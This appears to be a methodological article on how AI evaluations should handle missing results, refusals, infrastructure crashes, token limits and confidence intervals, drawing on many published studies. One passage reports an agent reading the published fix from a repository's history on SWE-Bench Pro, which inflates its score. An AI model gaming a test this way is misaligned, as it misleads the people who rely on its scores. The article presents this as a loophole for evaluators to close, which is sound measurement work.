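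| Timeout | The time limit is part of the task | The model's provider was slow, or the limit was arbitrary |
| Exhausted output limit | Users would face the same limit | The evaluator set it lower than users would |
| Refusal by the tested model | The target is how much the model helps its users | The target is what the model is able to do |
| Refusal by the judge | Never | Always |
| Unreadable answer | The model ignored clear instructions on format | The parser rejected a reasonable answer |

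A refusal can count as a failure or as a missing result, depending on what the evaluation is meant to measure. Suppose a model gets 100 hacking tasks, refuses 40 of them and completes 30 of the other 60. If the question is how much the product helps attackers today, refusals count as failures, because an ordinary user gets help with only 30% of the tasks. If the question is what an attacker could do after removing the model's safeguards, the 40 refused tasks have no result, and the answer is somewhere between 30% and 70%. Scoring refusals as failures seems strict in a test of useful skills, but it is lenient towards the developer in a test of dangerous ones because it assumes the model couldn't have done the tasks it refused.

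Crashes can be just as ambiguous. An agent that fills the disk with temporary files has made a mistake that would also matter in real use, but the log may show only that the machine stopped responding.

### Bias and worst-case bounds

Let $m$ be the share of results that are missing, $p_o$ the success rate among the observed runs, and $p_m$ the rate that the missing runs would have had. The true success rate is $(1-m)p_o+mp_m$. An evaluator who drops the missing runs reports $p_o$ instead, which has a bias of

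$$m(p_o-p_m).$$

Dropping failed, refused and unfinished runs doesn't bias the score if they would have succeeded as often as the others. But suppose 6% of runs are missing, and they would have passed 20% of the time while the observed runs pass 70% of the time. The reported score is then 3 points too high. Adding more runs doesn't reduce this error if the same share goes missing.

Scoring the missing runs as failures has a bias of $-mp_m$, or −1.2 points in this example. When $p_m$ is less than half of $p_o$, this comes closer to the true score than dropping the runs does. The better rule therefore depends on how the missing runs would have turned out, which we can't infer from the observed scores.

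An evaluator can avoid guessing how the missing runs would have turned out by reporting the lowest and highest possible pass rates. Suppose a share $m$ of runs is missing and the rest pass at rate $p_o$. If every missing run would have failed, the true pass rate is $(1-m)p_o$, and if every one would have passed, it is $(1-m)p_o+m$. These worst-case bounds differ by $m$.

OpenAI, for example, has reported results on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, because the other 23 did not run on its infrastructure. Suppose a model solves 70% of the 477, or about 334 problems. Its score on all 500 would be 66.8% if it failed the other 23 and 71.4% if it solved them all. The range extends further below 70% than above it because a failed problem scores 0%, which is further from 70% than the 100% for a solved one.

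Bounds are wider on a comparison than on a single score. If one model leads another by two points on 477 of the 500 problems, it could lead by as much as 6.5 points on all 500, or trail by 2.7. These extremes are unlikely because they require one model to solve all 23 missing problems and the other none. Using the same 477 problems for every model gives a fair comparison on those problems, but difficulties arise when someone compares the result with another developer's score on the full 500.

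### What happens when the crashes stop

Infrastructure errors are a common cause of missing results. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the containers, the isolated environments in which the agent works. Most of these errors were unrelated to the model's ability to solve the task.

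The cause was the way Anthropic's system enforced memory and processor limits. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of each for every task. The software that runs a container takes two settings, the resources it guarantees and the limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a momentary spike in memory use could end a run that would otherwise have succeeded. The leaderboard used a provider that let containers temporarily exceed their allocation.

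Anthropic then ran the whole benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no cap, using the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | Within noise |
| No cap | 0.5% | +6 points compared with strict enforcement |

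Tripling the resources removed nearly two thirds of the errors without clearly raising the score. According to Anthropic, most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway, because the agent hit the memory limit and lost its container while exploring, and had never been on the way to a correct solution. This is plausible, because an agent that doesn't know how to solve a task may try one memory-intensive tool after another.

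The scores alone are weaker evidence for this. Anthropic's figures imply that the success rate rose by about two points between the strict setting and the tripled one, while the share of crashed runs fell by 3.7 points. That rise is consistent with about half of the rescued runs passing, but it is also small enough to be chance. The claim therefore rests mainly on what Anthropic saw in the runs themselves, and the company does not say how many there were.

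Going from three times the recommended amount to no cap cut infrastructure errors by only another 1.6 points, but it raised the success rate by almost 4. Even if every run rescued from an infrastructure error had passed, more than half of that rise must have come from runs that had previously finished without one. The extra resources made the benchmark easier because agents had enough memory to install large packages, start memory-intensive processes and run heavy test suites.

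In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing the usual Python packages for data analysis. This works with generous resource limits, but with tight ones the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other AI models write the mathematics from scratch with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. The resource limit therefore affects which AI model looks better, and a crash of this kind reflects the agent's choices as well as the machine's limits.

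The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. It saw effects in the same direction, but of varying size, with its other models, and has not rigorously tested models from other developers. It also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model's API responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it did not measure this.

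Anthropic recommends publishing two figures for each task, the guaranteed resources and the limit at which the container is killed. The gap between them should be wide enough to prevent accidental crashes but narrow enough that scores at the two resource levels differ only by noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met both conditions. Anthropic also advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their resources.

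### Setting limits and repairing tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0

The Terminal-Bench team adopted this method for version 4.0 in 2026, with calibration experiments by Gian Segato, who had written Anthropic's post. The team ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than they needed, then chose lower settings that did not change the results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the leading models rarely or never reach.

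Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. Most of the remaining ones are refusals by the tested model or runs in which it exceeded its maximum output, and more memory would not fix either problem.

Claude Sonnet 5 had particular trouble with the output limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and it sometimes ran out of time as well. But the team had not switched on a setting that allows outputs of up to 128,000 tokens, which might have helped. Some of Sonnet 5's lost runs may therefore reflect the evaluators' settings, while its heavy token use is a property of the model that its users would also pay for. (Limits that evaluators set on purpose, to see what a model can do with a given amount of computing, are a separate matter.)

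The team also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because of refusals. Like dropping the missing results, removing tasks that models refuse makes the scores a better measure of skill at command-line work but a worse measure of how often a user would get the work done.

Changing a benchmark makes some old results unusable, and the version number now shows which ones. The number has three parts, and evaluators can tell from the part that changed what they have to pay for again.

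| Part of the version number | Examples of changes | What to do with old results |
|---|---|---|
| First (3.0.0 to 4.0.0) | New tasks, reworded prompts, different tools or resources | Rerun |
| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | A fairer test, a closed loophole, an adjusted judge | Regrade |
| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Documentation, fixes to an unreliable reference solution | Reuse |

The rule is based on what each option costs. If each run costs $5 and each judge's score costs $0.50, then 1,000 results cost $5,500 to rerun and score, $500 to regrade, and nothing to reuse. Regrading is possible only if the evaluator has kept the agents' work, so storing that work can avoid much of the cost of rerunning later.

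### Counting missing results as wrong

Recent studies have handled missing results in very different ways. The simplest rule is to score them all as wrong. *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 12,484 questions from Japanese medical licensing exams and gave zero for refusals, unreadable answers, server errors and lost items. Every model's score then has the same denominator, and no model can raise its accuracy by declining hard questions.

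That argument is strong for refusals, since a doctor who leaves an exam question blank gets no credit either. It is weaker for server errors, because a provider's temporary outage would lower its model's score for reasons unrelated to medicine.

Scoring refusals as wrong can also distort a comparison between two conditions. Xun and colleagues asked each model the image-based questions with and without the images, and used the drop in accuracy to measure how much the images helped. Without the images, GPT-5 models occasionally declined to answer because the figure was missing. A guess would sometimes have been right, so scoring these refusals as wrong makes the images look slightly more useful than they were. The team checked this by forcing the models to guess, but still scored refusals as wrong in its main results.

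When many results are missing, the rule for handling them can determine how models rank. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on questions about language and literature. In one part of the study, each model received up to ten rewordings of each of 222 questions, and an AI judge scored the answers. The reasoning version of Ministral 3, a small open-weight model, returned no readable answer to 757 of its 2,131 prompts (35.5%).

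| Model | Missing results scored as zero | Questions with at least one readable answer from the reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 Reasoning | 19.3% | 29.8% |
| Ministral 3 Instruct | 27.9% | 28.3% |

Scoring the failures as zero puts the instruction-following version almost 9 points ahead, but leaving them out puts the reasoning version 1.5 points ahead. The reasoning version's worst-case bounds run from 19.3% to about 55%, so this part of the study isn't enough to determine which model is better.

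In another part of the study, Foster and colleagues gave both models the original questions, and this time the reasoning version returned an answer to every one. Human experts gave it 29.7%, against 34.9% for the other version. The two parts used different settings and scorers, so they aren't directly comparable, but this result suggests that leaving out the failures made the reasoning model look better than it was. It may have failed more often on the questions it would have answered badly.

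The failed records contained token IDs but no readable text, so the fault could just as easily be in the software as in the model. A developer choosing a model for a product would want to know which, because a software fault might take an afternoon to fix.

Claude Fable 5, the top-scoring model, had 47 missing answers in the same part of the study, all blocked by a safety filter, according to the logs. They make up 2.2% of its total, so they could have lowered its score by at most about 2 points, and it led by 6. Scoring them as zero is fair when measuring what a literature student would get from the product, but not when measuring how well the model understands literature.

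### Leaving missing results out

Some evaluations have no wrong answers. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave twenty models short scenarios with two defensible choices, each reflecting a different cultural value. A model's score is the share of its answers that favour one of the two values. Scoring a refusal as zero would treat it as an answer favouring the other value, so there is a good case for leaving refusals out. Didenko and colleagues left them out when they calculated how closely repeated answers to the same scenario agreed. The bias formula still applies if a model tends to refuse the scenarios on which its answers would be unusual.

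Leaving results out of a comparison between many models can also waste a lot of data. In the part of the LALA study scored by human experts, only 41 of 4,012 responses were blank, or about 1%, but they were spread over 39 of the 236 questions. Restricting the comparison to questions that every model answered would therefore drop 17% of the benchmark. Among the questions that Foster and colleagues used for their main comparisons, this restriction changed no model's score by more than 1.3 points and did not change the top eight places. That is reassuring for the ranking, but the restriction lets blanks from one model affect which questions count for all the others, and the model with the most blanks has the most effect.

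### Reading the error logs

Excluding failed runs is easier to defend when the evaluator knows why they failed. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) collected 628,653 runs for *Propensity Inference*, a study of what leads language models to act against their users' wishes. About 6% of the runs they attempted failed to complete, and they considered two ways this could have biased their results.

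An agent's own action might crash the environment, which would remove certain kinds of behaviour from the data. Errors might also occur at random during a run, so that longer runs are more likely to be lost. These random errors cause bias even though they are unrelated to the model. Suppose each call to a model has a 0.1% chance of failing and ending the run. Successful runs take 20 calls, unsuccessful ones take 100, and the true success rate is 50%. About 2% of the successful runs and 10% of the unsuccessful ones are lost. That is 6% of all runs, and the success rate among the rest is 52%.

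Järviniemi and colleagues scanned the error messages and found that over 95% of the failures came from outside the evaluation, for example when the system could not fetch the key for a model's API. The errors also came in bursts, with every new run failing for a short time before the failures stopped. The researchers concluded that most of the lost runs had ended before the model produced any output, so its behaviour could not have affected which ones survived.

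If that is right, only the remaining 5% of the 6% that failed, or 0.3% of all runs, are worrying, and the worst-case bounds shrink from 6 points to 0.3. Reading error messages costs far less than repeating tens of thousands of runs. Outsiders can repeat this check only if the evaluator publishes the logs, as Kapoor and colleagues did for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

### When the judge refuses

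A judge's refusal is easy to overlook, but it should never count against the tested model. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether 25 AI judges changed their verdicts when the same questions were reworded. In one task, which asked which of two passages about COVID-19 better answered a query, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about a quarter of the prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5% and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none.

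Sonnet's 1,000 calls as a judge produced 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 answers that the software could not read. An evaluator who counted the refusals as format errors would report a format error rate of 42%. With refusals excluded, the rate was 22%. Clearer instructions might fix the format errors but probably not the refusals, so the two problems need different remedies.

Providers also label refusals differently. Anthropic's API calls them refusals, many others report a content filter, and Google's uses terms such as "safety". Software that recognises only one of these labels will report no refusals from the other providers' models.

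Bellibatlu and colleagues counted unreadable answers as disagreement but left out refusals, then calculated worst-case bounds. These put Sonnet's rate of agreement with itself across the two wordings between 48.6% and 74.6%. This range is too wide to be of much use, but a single figure would have hidden how uncertain the rate was. Restricting the comparison to the 187 of 250 items that all three Claude judges had answered barely changed any judge's result, so answering different items did not explain the differences between the judges. But this check can't correct for the fact that changing the wording sometimes changed whether a judge answered at all.

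In a safety evaluation, the responses that a judge refuses to score may well be the most dangerous ones. If so, dropping them would make the tested model look safer than it is. The evaluator should send them to another judge or to a person, and check that scorer's accuracy as they would any other scorer's.

### Following up a random part of the failures

Survey statisticians found a way to narrow the bounds without following up every missing result. Questionnaires sent by post are cheap, but many people don't return them. In-person interviews get far more answers but cost much more. In *The Problem of Non-Response in Sample Surveys* (1946), Census Bureau statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed combining the two. The survey posts its questionnaire to a large sample, then sends interviewers to a random subset of the people who did not reply. The answers from that subset are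 used to represent all the nonrespondents.

An AI evaluator can do the same by rerunning a random part of the failed runs with more care and more resources. The estimate is then

$$\hat\theta=(1-m)\,\bar y_{\text{observed}}+m\,\bar y_{\text{rerun}},$$

where the two averages are the success rates of the observed runs and the reruns. If the evaluator ran $n$ random tasks once each and reran $n_f$ of the failures, the variance is approximately

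$$\frac{V-mV_m}{n}+\frac{m^2V_m}{n_f},$$

where $V$ is the variance of all the outcomes and $V_m$ the variance among the missing ones. The square-root rule applies again. If a first attempt costs $c_1$ and a rerun $c_2$, the best share of the failures to rerun is

$$\sqrt{\frac{c_1}{c_2}\cdot\frac{V_m}{V-mV_m}},$$

up to a maximum of 100%. When a rerun costs no more than a first attempt and the missing outcomes vary as much as the rest, the evaluator should rerun all of the failures. This is the usual case after a short network outage. Sampling is worthwhile when each rerun needs a larger machine or an engineer's time.

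Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 tasks at $5 each. A hundred runs crash, and the other 900 succeed 60% of the time. Each rerun costs $20, and the crashed runs would have succeeded 30% of the time. By the formula, the evaluator should rerun about half of the crashed runs, for $1,000.

| Treatment of the 100 crashed runs | Extra cost | Expected score | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Total error (points) |
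|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | $0 | 60% | +3 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Drop them and run 200 more tasks | $1,000 | 60% | +3 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Score them as failures | $0 | 54% | −3 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Rerun a random 50 | $1,000 | 57% | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Spending $1,000 on reruns halves the total error (the square root of the mean squared error), while spending the same amount on new tasks hardly changes it. Rerunning all 100 would cost another $1,000 and reduce the standard error by less than 0.1 points.

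The evaluator has to choose the reruns at random, because engineers tend to start with the crashes that are easiest to fix, and those may come from the easiest tasks. Some reruns may fail again. If 5 of the 50 do, about 1% of the original results remain unresolved, and the worst-case bounds are one point apart instead of ten.

More resources can also change the test, as they did in Anthropic's experiment. Reruns should have enough memory to prevent accidental crashes, but not enough to allow solutions the other runs could not have used. A limit chosen by Anthropic's method would meet both conditions.

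Evaluators should repeat a failed run only when the evaluation infrastructure, rather than the model, caused the failure. Suppose an agent is equally likely to choose a heavy method, which always exceeds the task's memory limit, or a light one, which works 80% of the time. Its true success rate is 40%. If the evaluator repeats every crashed run until one finishes, only runs that use the light method count, and the measured rate rises to 80%. Before seeing any scores, evaluators should decide which error messages justify a rerun, and they should apply the same list to every model.

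The same design works for judge refusals. If an AI judge declines to grade 250 of 1,000 responses, the worst-case bounds are 25 points apart. Having experts label a random 60 of the 250 would replace that range with an estimate, and sampling only 60 would add a standard error of at most 1.6 points.

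## How much compute should each attempt be allowed?

Some attempts end without an answer because the evaluator stopped them. Most agent evaluations limit the tokens, steps, time or money that one attempt may use, and a tight limit leaves money for more tasks and more runs. Whether the limit also biases the score depends on the target quantity. Let $S(t)$ be the model's success rate when each attempt may use up to $t$ tokens. An evaluator who wants to know $S(T)$, the success rate with ample resources $T$, but stops every attempt at a lower limit $t$, gets a bias of

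$$S(t)-S(T).$$

A low token limit usually biases the score downward, and running more attempts does not correct this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives an illustration in which a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. A thousand attempts at the lower limit would have a standard error of only 0.7 points, but the score would be 25 points below the success rate at the higher limit.

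If the question is instead what the model can do for $2 a task, the limit is part of what is being measured, so counting an unfinished attempt as a failure causes no bias. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) defines its target this way, as the success rate of a model with a stated harness, budget and procedure. A company choosing a coding assistant usually needs this kind of figure, while a safety evaluator who wants to know what a well-funded attacker could do needs $S(T)$.

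### The AI Security Institute's studies

AISI and the security firm Irregular published their first results in March 2026. They ran private hacking tasks on models released through November 2025, with limits of 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. When an attempt's history grew too long for the model to read, software condensed it so the agent could continue. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token limit added about the same number of points to the success rate, and newer models gained more than older ones. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

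An attempt at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two simulated networks and found that raising the limit from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026) extended the work to software, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. Six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, attempted each task ten times. In five of the ten attempts, the model learned after each submission whether it was right. The study also reused AISI's hacking results, which covered ten models on short tasks and five on a long network attack called The Last Ones.

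| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual limit (tokens) | Highest limit tested | Gain above usual limit (points) | Where the curves flatten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command line) | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | Still rising for all six models |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Varies by model |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Early for the two oldest models, mostly still rising for the rest |
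| Humanity's Last Exam (academic) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | Mostly between the two limits |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | Within the usual limit |
| AISI hacking tasks | 71 | – | 50 million | – | Still rising for all ten models |
| The Last Ones | 1, with 32 steps | – | 100 million | – | Still rising for three of five models |

The software gains are small partly because McFadyen and colleagues measured them from the top of the usual range of limits. For TerminalBench, that starting point corresponds to a time limit of 3.3 hours, although the median task allows only 15 minutes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from 1 million tokens and reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks by 10 million. Most of the improvement therefore came within the range of limits that evaluators already use, and evaluations with limits at the lower end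 miss much of it.

"Still rising" is also a lenient label, because it covers any curve that gains at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because each of the 12 tasks is worth more than eight points.

Token limits also affect estimates of progress. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. It estimates the length of hacking task, in human time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that estimate from about 2 hours to 14. The trend across models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit. A higher limit helps less when models already complete the longest tasks available. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5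 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its short suite with only 2.5 million tokens.

### Why more reasoning can fail to raise scores

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard seems to point the other way. In 36 comparisons involving three Claude models and OpenAI's o4-mini, more reasoning gave equal or lower accuracy in 21. In their abstract, Kapoor and colleagues describe this as reasoning effort reducing accuracy in most runs, but the 21 include ties. If effort made no difference and no scores tied, the lower setting would still come out ahead in 21 or more of 36 independent comparisons about one time in five. The result is weak evidence that more reasoning lowers accuracy, though it also shows no consistent benefit.

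Kapoor and colleagues' result is compatible with AISI's because the two teams varied different things. Kapoor and colleagues changed how much a model reasons within a call, and their "high" setting gave the Claude models only 4,096 reasoning tokens. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per call throughout and varied the length of the whole attempt. On six of the leaderboard's nine benchmarks, agents that used more tokens in total tended to be more accurate.

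The scoring rules also differ. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission in an attempt was correct, so their curves can never fall. When they counted only the first or last submission in attempts without feedback, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. The leaderboard used a fresh run for each effort setting, so an agent could fail at high effort on a task it had passed at low effort. Crediting any correct submission suits an attacker who can see whether an exploit worked, but it is too generous for a patient who can't tell which of three diagnoses is right.

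Later studies of reasoning settings are mixed. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models. Models often solved more tasks overall at higher effort, but when GPT-5.6 Sol moved from "high" to "xhigh" on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks and failed eight that it had solved before. Each task had only one run per setting, and in a separate test with four runs, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce. The increase in cost was clearer. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, so effort acts more like a multiplier on spending than a limit.

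In *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), a test of particle physics analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 did poorly at low effort. It scored no higher at the maximum setting, which cost $69 a session, than at the default, which cost $34, but three sessions per setting were too few to tell the higher settings apart. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), higher effort raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's share of completed episodes from 55% to 100% and barely changed its token use.

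More compute can also bias a score upward. The original SWE-Bench Pro environment let agents find the published fix in the software's history. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at xhigh effort. Removing the history and restricting internet access lowered its score at xhigh from 77% to 59%. Evaluators should close such loopholes before they raise a compute limit, or they may mistake an agent's improved ability to find published fixes for improved programming.

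### Success as a function of spending

An evaluator who runs long attempts can report the score at every lower limit without more runs. If $\kappa_i$ is the number of tokens that attempt $i$ had used when it first succeeded, the score at limit $t$, $S(t)$, is the share of attempts with $\kappa_i\le t$. Plotting this share against tokens or dollars shows whether success was still rising when the evaluation stopped. The method works only if the agent doesn't pace itself to a limit it knows about. Different reasoning settings still need separate runs, because they change the model's behaviour from the first step.

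When an attempt is stopped at its limit, the evaluator knows that it had not finished, but not how it would have ended. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) therefore treats correct, wrong and unfinished attempts as three separate outcomes. In one of its examples, Qwen3-8B answered a mathematics question correctly after 1,478 tokens in one attempt, answered it wrongly after 3,032 in another, and reached the 4,096-token limit without answering in a third.

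Suppose that out of 100 attempts, 40 give correct answers, 20 give wrong answers and 40 reach the token limit before finishing. The success rate within the limit is 40%. With more tokens, it could be anywhere from 40%, if all the unfinished attempts failed, to 80%, if they all succeeded. Accuracy among the finished attempts is 67%, which probably overestimates the eventual success rate if the unfinished attempts involve harder tasks.

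If attempts have different limits, the evaluator can still estimate the curve by adding up, over each token count $u$ at which an attempt succeeded,

$$\hat S(t)=\sum_{u\le t}\hat U(u)\,\frac{d_u}{n_u},$$

where $\hat U(u)$ is the estimated chance that an attempt is still running just before $u$, $n_u$ is the number of attempts under observation at that point, and $d_u$ is the number that then succeed. A wrong final answer lowers $\hat U$, because that attempt can no longer succeed. The estimate is sound only if the limits have nothing to do with how well the attempts are going.

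A report should also give the share of unfinished attempts, because the same limit can affect two models very differently. *Budget Internalization* (2026) tested a small Qwen model on problems from AIME, a mathematics contest. A limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off 95% of the original model's answers but only 1% of those from a version trained to answer within about 4,000 tokens, so comparing their scores at that limit would mostly measure how brief their answers are.

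### Extending a random part of the unfinished attempts

High limits use a lot of compute mainly because some attempts run until they reach them. An evaluator can therefore treat unfinished attempts like failed runs, giving every task a low limit and then continuing only a random sample of the attempts that reach it.

Suppose an attempt costs $2 on average up to the low limit. By then 40% of attempts have succeeded, 20% have given a wrong answer and 40% are unfinished. Continuing an unfinished attempt to the high limit costs another $30 on average, and 30% of those attempts would then succeed. The true success rate at the high limit is therefore 52%.

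With $7,000, the evaluator can run 1,250 tasks at the low limit and continue a random 150 of the 500 unfinished attempts. If 45 of the 150 succeed, the estimate for all 500 is 150 successes. Adding the 500 early successes gives 650 out of 1,250, or 52%.

| Design | Tasks | Cost | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Total error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low limit only | 3,500 | $7,000 | −12 | 0.8 | 12.0 |
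| High limit for all | 500 | $7,000 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Low limit, then extend 150 of 500 | 1,250 | $7,000 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Low limit, then extend 60 of 200 | 500 | $2,800 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Matching the 1.9-point error with a high limit for every attempt would cost about $9,800. The last row shows a benchmark with only 500 tasks, where extending some of the attempts costs 60% less than extending all of them but gives a less precise score.

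The harness has to save each agent's files and history so that the attempt can resume where it stopped. Every agent should also receive the same information about its limit, because agents that expect to stop early may rush. The design estimates an average, so it can't show which tasks a model can solve. It also works poorly when late successes are very rare. If only 1% of unfinished attempts would succeed, there is a 22% chance that none of the 150 extended attempts would.

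Repeating the runs that hit a compute limit may show that the limit hardly mattered. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested whether agents could build cheap tools that do a task as well as the language model itself. The harness stopped 21 of the 60 runs at 5 million tokens, so the researchers repeated all 21 without that limit. Some improved substantially, but the number of runs that fell clearly short of the model's own performance dropped only from 48 to 47.

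Evaluators can also stop attempts whose outcome looks certain. *EarlyEval* uses classifiers trained on other agents' runs to predict at each step whether an attempt will succeed. On SWE-bench Verified, it halted about 35% of runs and saved 26% of the steps, while changing each agent's score by an average of 1.1 points. A new model's score could drop by more if it can recover from mistakes that older models couldn't, because the classifiers would halt its runs too soon. Letting a random tenth of the halted runs continue would reveal this bias and provide the data to correct it.

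### Choosing and reporting a limit

Irregular proposes judging limits by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI expects this cost to fall at first as the limit rises, then to increase once most of the extra tokens go to hopeless attempts, and suggests looking for the limit where it is lowest. That is a good way to find the most economical limit, but it can understate what a model can do. In the worked example, a success costs $5 at the low limit and $27 at the high one, but the low limit misses 12 points of ability, which a determined attacker could obtain for $100 per additional success.

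To measure performance with ample resources, the limit should be high enough that few attempts reach it or that performance has leveled off. *Morpheus.AI* (2026), an evaluation of agents that build models of living tissue, gave each run four hours and counted timeouts as outcomes. Only 4 of 225 runs with GPT-6.1 Sol and none of 375 with GPT-6 Luna reached the limit, so a longer limit could have changed the results very little.

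Past a certain point, dividing tokens among several attempts may work better than using them all on one. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to 100 million tokens on open-ended problems and kept the best solution. Agents at first improved faster than they would have by repeatedly starting over, but later improved more slowly. On a packing puzzle, splitting 100 million tokens among three sessions beat both one long session and ten short ones. The best result from several sessions is a fair measure of what a user could achieve if the user can tell which solution is best, but it should not be reported as the success rate of a single attempt.

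Readers usually can't check which limit an evaluator chose. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources for the benchmarks they studied and found that 69% did not report a token limit, 77% did not report a time limit, and 93% did not report a limit on turns.

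## How should labs and auditors divide a whole budget?

The best way to divide an evaluation budget depends on the decision the result will inform. A developer choosing between two versions of a model needs a different design from an auditor who has to rule out a rare harm, even with the same tasks and prices. Published error bars are of limited help to either, because most reflect only part of the uncertainty.

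### What published intervals count

A system card is the report on testing and safety that a developer publishes with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5* card, from August 2025, explains that the company calculates confidence intervals for its tests of dangerous capabilities by resampling the model's attempts at each problem. The set of problems stays fixed, so the intervals cover only within-task variance. OpenAI warns that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals", especially when a model has had few attempts at a problem and passed or failed nearly all of them. If it passed all four attempts, every resample also contains four passes, and the problem adds nothing to the interval's width.

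Suppose a model attempts 100 problems four times each, with the variance components used earlier (0.16 between tasks and 0.09 within them). Resampling the attempts gives an interval for these fixed problems that extends about 3 points on either side of the score. An interval for all problems of the same kind would extend about 8 points. With very few attempts per problem, resampling makes even the interval for the fixed problems too narrow. With three attempts, the margin is about 18% too small on average because resampling underestimates the spread between attempts.

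Messing found similar practices among public benchmarks.

| Published result | What its error bars count |
|---|---|
| MLE-bench, PaperBench, Vals.ai | Repeated runs |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Repeated runs within each task |
| AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena | The choice of prompts or matches |
| SWE-bench, tau-bench | Nothing (no interval) |

Outside testers do this too. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran each of its question sets ten times on GPT-5 and reported the standard deviation across the ten scores. On its virology test, GPT-5 scored 41.4% with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. That standard deviation reflects only the variation between repeats of the same questions.

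The newest cards are not clearly better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) omits the explanation of intervals from its introduction to the capability tests. Elsewhere it uses Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions from independent trials, on a test in which the model answered each of 400 questions three times. For a score of 69%, the margin would be about 2.6 points if OpenAI counted 1,200 independent answers and 4.5 points if it counted 400 questions. OpenAI does not specify in the caption which count it used.

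OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* card, from July 2026, reports that the new models scored below GPT-5.5 on two biology tests and suggests that noise could explain the drop. One of the tests has 156 questions, so a score of 48% has a standard error of about 4 points if the questions are independent. The standard error is probably larger, because the questions come in groups of three about the same laboratory protocol. The card also reports that OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks in CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, because of infrastructure problems. Depending on the six missing tasks, the score on all 40 could fall anywhere in a 15-point range, which a confidence interval based on repeated runs would not show.

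Anthropic reported standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points for one science benchmark when it launched Claude Fable 5.1, according to Vellum, a company that sells AI development tools. The new model scored 52.6% and its predecessor 24.7%, so the improvement is far too large to be due to chance.

Evaluators can fix the most common problem without buying more runs. Indeed's *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026) recommends the bootstrap, which recalculates the score on many random resamples of the data. To estimate performance on all tasks of a given kind, the evaluator should resample tasks, keeping each task's runs together.

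### Choosing between checkpoints

During training, a developer saves many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and must decide which to keep. The developer needs only the difference between two checkpoints' scores, so both should attempt the same tasks and be scored by the same judge. Expert labels add little because most of the judge's leniency cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Most of the budget should go to repeated runs of cheap tasks.

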